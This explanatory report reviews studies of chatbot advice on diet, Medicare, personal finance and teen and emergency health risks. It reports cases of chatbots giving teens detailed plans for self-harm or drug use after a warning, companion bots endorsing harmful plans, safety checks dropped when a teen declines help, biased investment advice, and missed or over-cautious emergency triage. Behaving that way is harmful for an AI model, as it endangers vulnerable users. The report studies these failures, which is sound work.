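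He turned out to have bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was fairly common when sedatives contained bromide and is now rare. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that the advice was always to cut down on sodium. As a former nutrition student, he decided to try cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

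The doctors who treated a man for bromide poisoning after he sought diet advice from ChatGPT never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what it told him. They could only guess from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, which is true in some uses, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred the publication to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

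In *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Packer writes that AI recommended the swap, but the case report doesn't establish this. Packer also makes the useful objection that the man already distilled his own water, and that a psychiatrist would want to know whether he had paranoid tendencies or an unhealthy preoccupation with pure food before he used ChatGPT. Eichenberger and colleagues describe his diet as extremely restrictive and found that he lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate, so ChatGPT was at most part of the problem.

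A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show how much can depend on a missing follow-up question, since the right answer to "what can replace chloride?" is different for a chemist and a cook. The more obvious question, what to use instead of salt, is also risky for older adults. The usual substitute, potassium chloride, is safe for most people but can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone with kidney disease or on certain blood pressure medicines.

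### Muscle, malnutrition and medicines in later life

Dieting also poses different risks for older adults, who lose muscle along with fat and find the muscle hard to regain. This loss of strength makes falls more likely. Unintended weight loss can be a symptom of illness or malnutrition, so a chatbot that congratulates an 80-year-old on it may be missing an important warning sign.

The limited evidence on muscle loss is not encouraging. In a study summarised in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, Ponzo and colleagues asked nutrition experts to compare ChatGPT's diet advice for several diseases with clinical guidelines. Agreement was lowest for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle and strength that often comes with age, at 55.5%, compared with 73.3% for fatty liver disease. ChatGPT also sometimes gave contradictory or inappropriate advice for patients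 with several illnesses at once, as many people over 65 have.

Chatbots did better with Lafqih's simulated patients, some of whom had malnutrition or kidney disease, but the chatbots in that test received a full medical file. An older adult who types "how do I lose 5 kilos" supplies none of that information, and may not realise that an earlier kidney test is relevant to their diet.

Food can also interfere with medicines. A sudden change in how many leafy greens a person eats can alter the effect of warfarin, and grapefruit can raise the level of some cholesterol drugs in the blood. A useful audit would include each diet question twice, once with a list of medicines and once without, and record whether the chatbot asked for the missing list. Using only the version with the list would test the chatbot's knowledge but miss the mistake an older user is most likely to encounter, which is diet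 advice given without asking about medicines.

Giving a chatbot good documents can at least improve its knowledge. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* describes a test of 30 questions about diet and heart disease. A model that retrieved passages from guidelines gave more reliable answers than ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity or the same model without the guidelines. None of the guideline-based answers was harmful, but they were harder to read because the model used the guidelines' technical language.

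## Are the answers on money and health insurance accurate?

Chatbots explain money and health insurance well in general terms. They are much less reliable when the right answer depends on facts the person hasn't mentioned, as it often does on these topics. The evidence is less complete than for food or sexual health. The main academic tests of Medicare answers used chatbots that are several generations old, and the most thorough study of financial advice doesn't cover insurance.

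For older adults, the answer to a money question often depends on their health. Suppose a woman would get $2,000 a month from Social Security, the US state pension, if she claimed it at 67. If she claims at 62 instead, she gets 30% less, or $1,400. By 67 she has collected $84,000, but from then on she gets $600 a month less than if she had waited. Ignoring inflation and interest, waiting pays off only if she lives past about 78 years and 8 months, so a chatbot can't advise her well without asking about her health. If she claims early and changes her mind, she can withdraw the claim only within the first year, and has to repay what she has received.

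### Medicare answers, old tests and newer ones

Langston, Charness and Boot (2023), in *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?*, tested two chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard (now Gemini), and two voice assistants, Alexa and Google Assistant, on Medicare terms and general knowledge. They compared the answers with those of a large representative sample of people on Medicare. Both chatbots did significantly better than the beneficiaries on terms and on knowledge. Google Assistant did worse than the beneficiaries on both, and Alexa did worse on terms.

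Doing better than the average beneficiary is fairly easy, because plenty of people on Medicare don't understand it. The comparison is useful for someone who would otherwise rely on their own knowledge, but it doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong. In *Exploring artificial intelligence-powered virtual assistants*, Langston, Hattakitjamroen and colleagues (2025) asked the same four products about Medicare, long-term care insurance (which helps pay for a nursing home or care at home) and finding local services. Coders marked 6% of Bard's answers inaccurate, compared with 60% of Alexa's. Bard also added a lot of extra information to 79% of its answers, and ChatGPT-4 to 37%. The researchers consider this a possible drawback, since an older reader has to find the relevant part.

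These scores are now out of date. More recent checks are less rigorous, but they show what kinds of mistake to look for. In *Should you trust AI for Medicare, Social Security or long-term-care advice?*, Eisenberg (July 2025) reported asking seven chatbots to help with the biggest choice most people face when they join Medicare. They can take original Medicare and add a private "Medigap" policy to cover the costs it leaves them, or choose a private Medicare Advantage plan, which usually costs less but restricts which doctors they can see.

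All seven explained the pros and cons clearly, and Eisenberg found only one false statement. Claude said people have eight months after joining Part B, which covers doctors' visits, to buy Medigap without answering medical questions, but they have only six. Eight months is the length of a different Medicare window, for people who leave a job with health insurance, which may explain the error. An insurer could refuse someone with diabetes who relied on Claude's answer and applied in the seventh month.

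A more common omission, by ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Meta AI, was the warning that a person who picks Medicare Advantage and later wants to switch back may be unable to get a Medigap policy, or may have to pay far more for it. That matters most to people who fall ill after choosing the cheaper plan. But this was one question from one journalist, and a follow-up might well have prompted the warning.

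In a larger test, experts from Choice Mutual, a company that sells insurance through agents, checked the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for 500 Medicare queries. They found errors in 13% of the summaries, according to Kiplinger's *Google's AI Overview Is Wrong About Life Insurance 57% of the Time*. Choice Mutual's chief executive recommends using a veteran agent instead, but the company has a financial interest in that advice.

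One of its examples of a dangerous error looks partly mistaken itself. Google's summary stated that people can delay Medicare without penalty if they have health cover through their own or a spouse's employer. Kiplinger reports that the experts objected that this is true only of larger employers. But cover from a current job protects people aged 65 and over from the Part B penalty whatever the employer's size. At firms with fewer than 20 employees, the usual danger is that the employer's plan may refuse bills that Medicare would have covered, because Medicare should pay first. Medicare is complicated enough that even people who sell insurance make mistakes about it, so an audit's grades can be wrong too. *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (Dugan, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that trained human counsellors also make mistakes.

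### A late sign-up for Part B

Most people have a seven-month window to sign up for Medicare Part B, which the insurer Aetna describes as the month they turn 65 plus the three months on either side. The federal government doesn't have to notify them before the window opens. The Medicare Rights Center (2026), a charity that advises people on Medicare, wants Congress to change that.

According to the government's page *Avoid late enrollment penalties*, the usually lifelong penalty for missing the window is an extra 10% of the standard premium for each full year a person could have had Part B but didn't:

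monthly penalty = 10% × full years of delay × standard premium

The standard Medicare Part B premium will rise from $202.90 a month in 2026 to $209.40 in 2027, according to *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

Joan, an invented example, turned 65 in June 2023, so her enrollment window closed at the end of September. In January 2027 she asks a chatbot, "I'm 68 and never signed up for Part B. Will I have to pay a penalty?" Forty months have passed since the window closed, which counts as three full years. Her monthly penalty is 0.10 × 3 × $209.40 = $62.82, which brings her premium to $272.22, and Medicare rounds that to $272.20. She would pay about $754 extra a year, or about $15,000 over 20 years if the premium stayed the same, though it will probably rise.

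That calculation assumes she had no cover that counts. Other answers are possible:

| Joan's situation since turning 65 | Penalty | Monthly premium in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No cover, or only cover from a former employer | 30% | $272.20 |
| Cover from her own job until she retired in December 2024 | 20% | $251.30 |
| Cover from her husband's current job, still running | None | $209.40 |
| Income low enough for her state to pay the premium | None | Nothing |

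In the second row, the months when she had insurance through her job don't count, and she then missed the eight-month window that opened when she retired. The chatbot therefore has to ask when she turned 65, whose job any insurance came from, and when that person stopped working. It should also ask about her income, because the state may help her if it is low, while a single person with more than $112,000 a year pays a surcharge of at least $83.70 a month. Living abroad can matter too, because some people who return to the United States get a special period to sign up without a penalty, according to AARP.

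"Did you have health insurance?" is a bad question here because only coverage from a current job counts. Many people keep their old employer's plan for a while after leaving, at their own expense, under a law called COBRA. Joan would truthfully answer yes because of her COBRA coverage, and a chatbot that accepted her answer would tell her she owed nothing. She might then put off signing up for another year.

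A chatbot can also get the rule right and the amount wrong. CMS published the 2027 premium on 17 November 2026, so a model that doesn't search the web would probably use an older one. With the 2026 premium, Joan's total comes to $263.80 instead of $272.20, a much smaller mistake than missing the COBRA problem. Medicare Interactive, a specialist site, warns in its *AI Overview Disclaimer* that its AI summaries may be outdated or lack important context, and that users are responsible for checking them.

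### A lifetime of following ChatGPT's advice

Medicare has official rules to check an answer against, but there are none for how much a 40-year-old should save, and it takes decades to find out whether the advice was good. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *AI Financial Advice* by simulating people's whole lives.

Researchers asked 1,000 American adults, recruited through Prolific, to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the next year, and one asked how to invest. They kept the messages from 952 people. They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 and retire at 65, and repeated the steps for every year of each life.

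In one case, the simulated person was 26, earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The program picked messages that a 25-year-old had written and replaced the numbers with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, with $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for a broad stock fund. The simulation then randomly drew a year of pay changes and market returns, and the person moved to the next year with new messages.

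The broad advice was sound. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in financial wealth by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. The simulated people also held mostly diversified funds and gradually reduced their share of stocks after about 45. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. These results support the view that chatbots can widen access to financial advice, because many people can't afford a planner. However, the simulation assumes that people follow the advice faithfully for decades, and nobody knows how many would.

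The advice was worse when something went wrong. After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice implied cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economists' model, people draw on those savings and barely cut their spending. GPT-5.2 also tended to advise on where to put new money while leaving old investments alone, so after a few good years in the stock market, a person could end up taking more risk than they had planned.

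In retirement, over 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 advised were at or below 4% of savings a year. This matches a popular rule of thumb, but almost nobody in the economists' model withdraws so little. A retired couple with $500,000 who withdrew 4% would live on $20,000 a year plus their pensions, and might die with most of the money unspent. To get people in their model to save as much as GPT-5.2 advised, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume that people value next year's spending about 3% more than this year's, whereas economists normally assume they value it less.

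That criticism is less convincing for older adults. The simulation includes job loss, market falls and early death, but not nursing-home bills, which give a 75-year-old a good reason to hold money back. Eisenberg cites an estimate of around $100,000 a year for a shared room. The study also has too few respondents over 70 and leaves out insurance, so it is much better evidence about working-age adults than about pensioners.

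### The person who writes the question

The quality of the advice depended partly on the question. Only 34% of respondents gave any dollar amount when describing their finances. Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a structured prompt that listed all the relevant facts about the person, stated assumptions about tax and investment returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. The advice on job loss and retirement spending improved, but the model still neglected old investments. Choukhmane says in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that regular people don't write their prompts the way a finance professor does.

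The researchers then ran the simulation with messages from one group at a time. Advice based on messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to about 4% less wealth at 60. Women's messages also led to about 4% less wealth than men's, and messages from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice led to nearly 6% less.

To test whether the model treated women differently or women asked different questions, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." For women's messages labeled female, the model recommended a share of diversified stocks 1.5 percentage points lower than for men's messages labeled male. The effect of this gap is small in a single year but accumulates over time. About two-thirds of the gap came from what women wrote, and the rest from the label.

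Designing chatbots to ask for missing numbers would help more than telling users to write better prompts. People who know least about money are also least likely to volunteer the right details, so advice on prompts will mostly help those who need it less.

### Seven chatbots, seven answers

Advice also varies between chatbots. In August 2025, researchers in Georgia and Rome asked the free versions of seven chatbots for advice about three invented households, changing only the race and sex of the head of the household. Quartz (2026) reports that the recommended emergency fund for the same family of four ranged from $19,500 to $37,500.

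For a hypothetical 30-year-old with $300,000 to invest, Gemini declined to give an allocation and the other chatbots recommended putting 15% to 40% in stocks. In *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, White compares this with a popular rule that would put 70% of a 30-year-old's money in stocks. But this investor had a low tolerance for risk and a ten-year horizon, so 40% is hardly a mistake. The disagreement among chatbots is the bigger concern, since most people ask only one and never see it.

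The profile closest to an older adult's situation was a retired 67-year-old who asked how much to withdraw each year. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that all seven chatbots suggested 4% for every profile, but Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some profiles. On savings of $500,000, the difference is $5,000 a year.

DeepSeek gave the most worrying answer, recommending 75% in bonds for a household headed by an African American man and 30% for the white households. Some variation between answers is random. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same questions five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Random variation of that size is hard to reconcile with a 45-point gap, although DeepSeek may be less consistent than GPT-5.2.

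Newer models may show less demographic bias. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. The models showed little sign of the usual demographic biases, but they still gave identical clients different advice.

### Medical bills and other complicated cases

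In *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, Schlosky and Raskie (2025) presented 21 difficult situations to ChatGPT-4.0, and Raskie, a certified financial planner, judged the advice. One client had used up his savings on cancer treatment and was taking money out of his retirement account. Schlosky had told ChatGPT to be empathetic, and it replied kindly that such withdrawals should be a last resort, but it offered no practical alternative. A human adviser might have suggested negotiating with the hospital or applying for its financial assistance.

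The same version made fewer arithmetic errors than ChatGPT-3.5 but did not account for tax on lottery winnings. In a shorter check with ChatGPT-5.0, the arithmetic improved again but the advice was still inadequate, according to Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026). This is the opinion of one planner, who knew he was judging a chatbot. Still, the pattern of better arithmetic and missing options is consistent with the advice on job loss in the much larger simulation.

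Sometimes a chatbot's answer changes completely when the user gives it more details. A financial planner told NPR that a chatbot had confidently recommended one legal structure for her business, then switched to another after she supplied more details (Michigan Public, *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*). She knew enough to continue past the first answer, but an older couple asking whether to put their house in a trust might stop there.

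### Who asks about money, and what is known about teenagers

Most figures on how many people ask chatbots about money come from companies with something to sell. AARP's *The Do's and Don'ts of Using AI for Financial Planning* cites a 2025 survey by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, in which 30% of baby boomers (then about 61 to 79) had asked AI for financial advice. Just over 80% of those boomers said their finances had improved as a result. Boomer Magazine's *Can AI Replace Financial Planners?* reports that two-thirds of all the Americans in the survey who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice. If the 30% also counts only people who have used generative AI, the share of all boomers is lower.

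Pearl.com, which sells AI answers backed by human experts, found less favourable results. FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025) reports that 19% of respondents to Pearl.com's survey said bad AI advice had cost them more than $100, rising to 27% among Gen Z users. Each company's findings suit its business, and both companies relied on people's own judgement of how AI had affected their finances.

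The Gen Z figure is about the closest this evidence gets to teenagers, but Gen Z usually means people born between 1997 and 2012, so most of them were already adults in 2025. The figure doesn't separate out people aged 13 to 17, and it doesn't measure whether the advice Gen Z received was accurate. Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed only adults. Schlosky and Raskie included a case about gambling winnings, but a teenager who has lost their savings on a betting app needs a different kind of help.

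Teenagers usually make smaller money mistakes than pensioners and have more time to recover from them, though large student loans and gambling habits are exceptions. Teenagers also face different legal rules. A low-cost index fund is a reasonable suggestion for the adult in the MIT study who asked where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. A 16-year-old American who asks the same thing generally needs a parent to open the account, and can pay into a retirement account only if he has earnings from work. The chatbot therefore has to ask the user's age if he doesn't mention it.

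## How often do chatbots miss danger or cause harm?

General-purpose chatbots now recognise most emergencies that a user describes plainly. They do worse when a user only hints at danger, when an eating disorder looks like ordinary dieting, and when a teenager turns down help. Published failure rates range from about 5% to over 70%, largely because researchers count different things as failures. Nobody knows how often these failures injure anyone. Most of the tests concern mental health, which researchers have studied far more closely than sexual health, food or money.

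### Posing as teenagers in 2025

In the best-known persona test, CCDH wrote 20 prompts for each of three invented 13-year-olds, about self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. It sent all 60 prompts to ChatGPT 20 times and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. The rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66%, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of CCDH's report. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) gives 44% for self-harm, so the rate for drugs and alcohol must have been about 50%.

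CCDH campaigns for regulation, chose prompts likely to expose failures and graded the answers itself, so the 53% doesn't measure how often a typical 13-year-old gets dangerous advice. The repeats also went through a programming interface, which may lack some of the app's safeguards. But Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the chats and found much the same thing. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then supplied a detailed, personal plan for it. OpenAI responded that it was still working on the chatbot. Provocative prompts are a fair test of safeguards meant to protect children, because children may well ask the same questions.

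Brewster and colleagues used more neutral graders. One researcher posed as a teenager and tried three scenarios on each of 25 chatbots. The scenarios, adapted from medical teaching cases, involved suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

| Share of conversations | General-purpose chatbots (30) | Companion chatbots (45) |
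|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

Across all 25 chatbots, only 47% of the responses were appropriate. That average makes chatbots look worse than most users would find them, because 15 of the 25 were companions, which had a median of 1.8 million visits a month, against 152 million for general-purpose chatbots. But a teenager who regularly confides in a companion is probably more likely to take a crisis to it. Brewster told Science News that it was hard to generalize about the chatbots' quality because the study didn't compare them with real clinicians.

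Companion chatbots also did badly in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025). Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and asked each of ten chatbots to support six bad ideas. Clark reports that they endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), although the paper's tables add up to 20. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one idea, while a companion called Nomi endorsed five.

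The chatbots' responses depended heavily on the type of idea. All ten opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no humans, and three went along with a veiled reference to suicide. Three also supported a 14-year-old boy's wish to date a 24-year-old teacher, and six failed to suggest that he tell an adult. Clark chose the chatbots, wrote the scenarios, pressed for a clear answer and scored the results alone, so the 32% is a rough figure. It falls to about one in five if the scenario about the girl staying in her room is excluded.

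Common Sense Media and its Stanford psychiatrists ran the most realistic of the 2025 tests, using teenage accounts with parental controls where available. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. All four usually replied appropriately to a single, explicit message about suicide or self-harm. But they often missed warning signs that the testers spread over several messages in longer conversations. For example, they suggested physical explanations for psychiatric symptoms or got sidetracked by details.

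The company Mpathic found a similar pattern in role plays of 10 to 15 turns designed by 50 clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but did worse on eating disorders, especially when the user talked about discipline, fitness or healthy eating. Together with CCDH's 66% figure, this makes dieting the most worrying of the everyday subjects teenagers ask about. A risky question about dieting can look just like a harmless one, so a chatbot may answer it helpfully with a menu that has far too few calories.

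### SAFE-Teen and the teenager who won't take advice

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, examined what happens when a teenager resists help. Twelve clinicians experienced in treating adolescents wrote 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with a chatbot, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies.

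At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. Everything before the split was identical, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's response. This branching turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions.

The team tested 18 models, each with and without a "teen-aware" system prompt (instructions that a company gives the chatbot and the user doesn't see). The prompt included the user's age range, 13 to 17, and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the resulting 32,555 conversations against 22 criteria, covering subjects such as suicide risk, eating disorders, medication advice and urgent sexual health needs.

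Without the prompt, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, and with it 24.9%. The researchers counted a criterion as failed for a whole scenario if the chatbot failed it in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions, so these rates are not the share of conversations that went wrong. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, chatbots failed 20% to 24% of the time without the prompt and about 13% with it. Those conversations favour the chatbots because they include only cases where the chatbot offered help. Still, the risk of failure in a single conversation is probably well below the headline rate.

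The differences between models were very large. The overall percentages below come from adding up the paper's counts.

| Model | All criteria, no prompt | All criteria, teen-aware prompt | Acute harm, teen-aware prompt | Medical and therapeutic limits, teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 29% | 8% | 11% | 5% |
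| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal reasoning | 40% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 14% | 11% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | 16% | 12% | 31% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 20% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61% | 31% | 30% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61% | 44% | 48% | 47% |

With the prompt, Meta's Muse Spark failed about half as often on extra-high reasoning as on minimal reasoning. This matters because few people pay for chatbots, and free versions often use smaller models or less reasoning.

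The prompt worked best on behaviour it explicitly forbade. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. When a teenager disclosed self-harm, the chatbots were required to check for injury and suicidal intent, and they failed this criterion in close to 75% of cases. Many of these failures were omissions, so the replies could have been kind and sensible in what they did say.

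Some of the other failures are debatable. Even with the prompt, chatbots broke the rule against diagnosing physical illness 66% of the time. Telling a 16-year-old who describes an itch that "this is thrush" counts as a diagnosis. The answer may be wrong, because other infections cause similar symptoms, but it may also be right and spare her a week of worry. Such a reply might get full marks in an audit of sexual health answers but fail SAFE-Teen.

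How the teenager reacted to limits and offers of help affected failure rates more than how openly they described the problem. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures without the prompt rose by about 12 percentage points on both drug misuse and mental health diagnosis, and by about 10 on medication advice. With the prompt, the rise was 4 points for drug misuse but still 10 for mental health diagnosis. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 with it.

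Mock and colleagues also read the working text that nine of the models produce before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when this text did not mention the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for every necessary step, and 14% when it included a full plan. In the few cases where the text recorded a decision to skip a step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help. Respecting a refusal is usually polite, but it can be wrong in a crisis.

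SAFE-Teen avoids some weaknesses of the earlier tests because clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped write the criteria, but its grading is still imperfect. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinicians on 91% of the 612 ratings where most of them agreed, but mostly on whether a criterion applied at all. It agreed with them less on the 58 ratings of how well the chatbot had responded, and the clinicians often disagreed with one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the models tested, though it rated GPT-6.1 Sol much higher than itself. No teenager took part or checked the simulated messages.

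The difference between CCDH's 53% and SAFE-Teen's 24.9% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different prompts, standards and ways of counting. Comparing the kinds of failure is more reliable. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that chatbots missed warning signs spread over a conversation, and indirect risk is still a serious weakness a year later. Newer models aren't always safer. Without the prompt, Gemini 4 Argon failed as often as Gemini 3.6 Flash. But with suitable instructions, the best models now fail 10% of the time or less, even when a single bad branch counts against them. SAFE-Teen did not test companion apps such as Character.AI, so it is unclear whether Brewster's poor results for companions still hold.

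### Medical emergencies at any age

The most widely reported test of emergencies is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). It tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 51.6% of the emergencies, it advised care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

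That figure covers 64 responses to just four cases, each describing either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%). In a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, it never made this mistake.

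ChatGPT Health also showed its suicide helpline banner inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. This failure is easier to interpret than the asthma result because the inconsistency is clear without judging how urgent the case is.

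Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six general-purpose models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage depended on how the models had to answer:

- With Ramaswamy's exact wording and format, it was 17%.
- With a message written the way a patient might write it, and a free-text answer, it was 50%.
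- With the same patient-style message but a single-letter answer, it was 21%.

The 50% is less alarming than it sounds, because the free-text answers generally told the patient to see a doctor that day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two AI judges had to fit this advice into one of the four levels, and the nearest was often "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked 23 answers from across the test rated 20 of them safe. That doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, whose case produced most of the failures, had to go straight to the emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay.

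The retest doesn't show that the chatbots are safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but they withdrew that general claim after the fuller test. They concede that their design can't fully separate worse advice from harsher scoring. The asthma case without test results led to under-triage in every format. The 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it suggests they may have trouble recognizing illnesses that are getting worse but don't yet look dramatic.

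Other recent tests found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, but each percentage is based on only 50 responses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found under-triage in 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). But the typical message in that study was 564 words long and contained every relevant fact, which is more than most people in a crisis would type.

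In Weilnhammer's test, 97% of the errors were recommendations for care that was too urgent. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never under-triage. But half the cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* needed emergency care, so that policy would have been right only 50% of the time. The six models tested were right 89% of the time. Excessive caution can also harm patients, for example by leaving them with a large bill or keeping a frail 80-year-old in a waiting room overnight.

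None of these studies focuses on people over 65, whose emergencies are often less obvious. An older person can have a heart attack without chest pain or become confused because of an infection. If chatbots are weakest when the danger isn't obvious, they may do worse for this age group than they do overall.

### Older users and people with memory loss

*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to a persona test for older adults. It tested ten models, each on 500 prompts about risks that increase with age. One prompt was about repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is much more dangerous at 85 than at 30. Others covered medication, unsuitable financial advice and scams. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 10.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.1 at 43.8%.

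To meet the strict standard for safety, a response had to mention the age-related risk explicitly and avoid encouraging the dangerous act. GPT-5.1 failed both requirements in only 13.6% of cases. It failed one in another 30.2%, so some of those responses may have given safe advice without mentioning age. Fan and colleagues had also used a model to filter the prompts for hidden risks, so the rates don't describe everyday questions. When asked directly whether a prompt was risky, most models recognised the danger in at least 60% of cases, often much more than their answers suggested. As with SAFE-Teen, models often failed to reply safely even when they could recognise the risk.

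No published persona test appears to simulate a user with memory loss. Weilnhammer and colleagues included some confused patients, but in those cases a relative could write the message. Single prompts can't reveal the most obvious problem, which is that a user may forget an answer and act on the same advice twice. For example, a man with early dementia asks at eight in the morning whether it's time for his blood pressure tablet, and takes it when the chatbot says yes. At nine he has forgotten, so he asks again in a new conversation, gets the same answer and takes a second dose. Each answer looks correct on its own. A useful test would run over several days, with a simulated user who repeats questions and misremembers the answers.

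### Why a failure rate is not an injury rate

A bad answer hurts someone only if a person in danger receives it, acts on it and comes to harm as a result. In simple form:

injuries = people asking × share in danger × failure rate × share who act on the failure × share of those who get hurt

Audits measure only the failure rate, but the number of injuries also depends on how many people act on bad answers. To use invented numbers, suppose a million teenagers ask a chatbot about their health and 1% of them, or 10,000, are in danger. If the chatbot fails 25% of those 10,000, 2,500 get a bad answer. If 10% of the 2,500 follow it or put off getting help, and 4% of those 250 get hurt who otherwise wouldn't have been, there are 10 injuries. At the same failure rate, there would be one injury if only 1% acted on the bad answer, and 50 if half did.

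The other 7,500 teenagers in danger got an adequate answer, and some may have sought help because of it. If 2% did so and 4% of those would otherwise have been hurt, the chatbot prevented 6 injuries. If 4% sought help instead of 2%, it prevented 12 and did more good than harm. People who favor access and people who favor restriction could therefore both accept the 25% figure and still disagree about whether teenagers are better off.

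Multiplying the shares also assumes that they are unrelated, which is probably wrong. In SAFE-Teen, teenagers who resisted help got worse answers, and real teenagers who resist help may also be the ones most likely to act on a bad answer. In that case, the true number of injuries would be higher than the calculated number.

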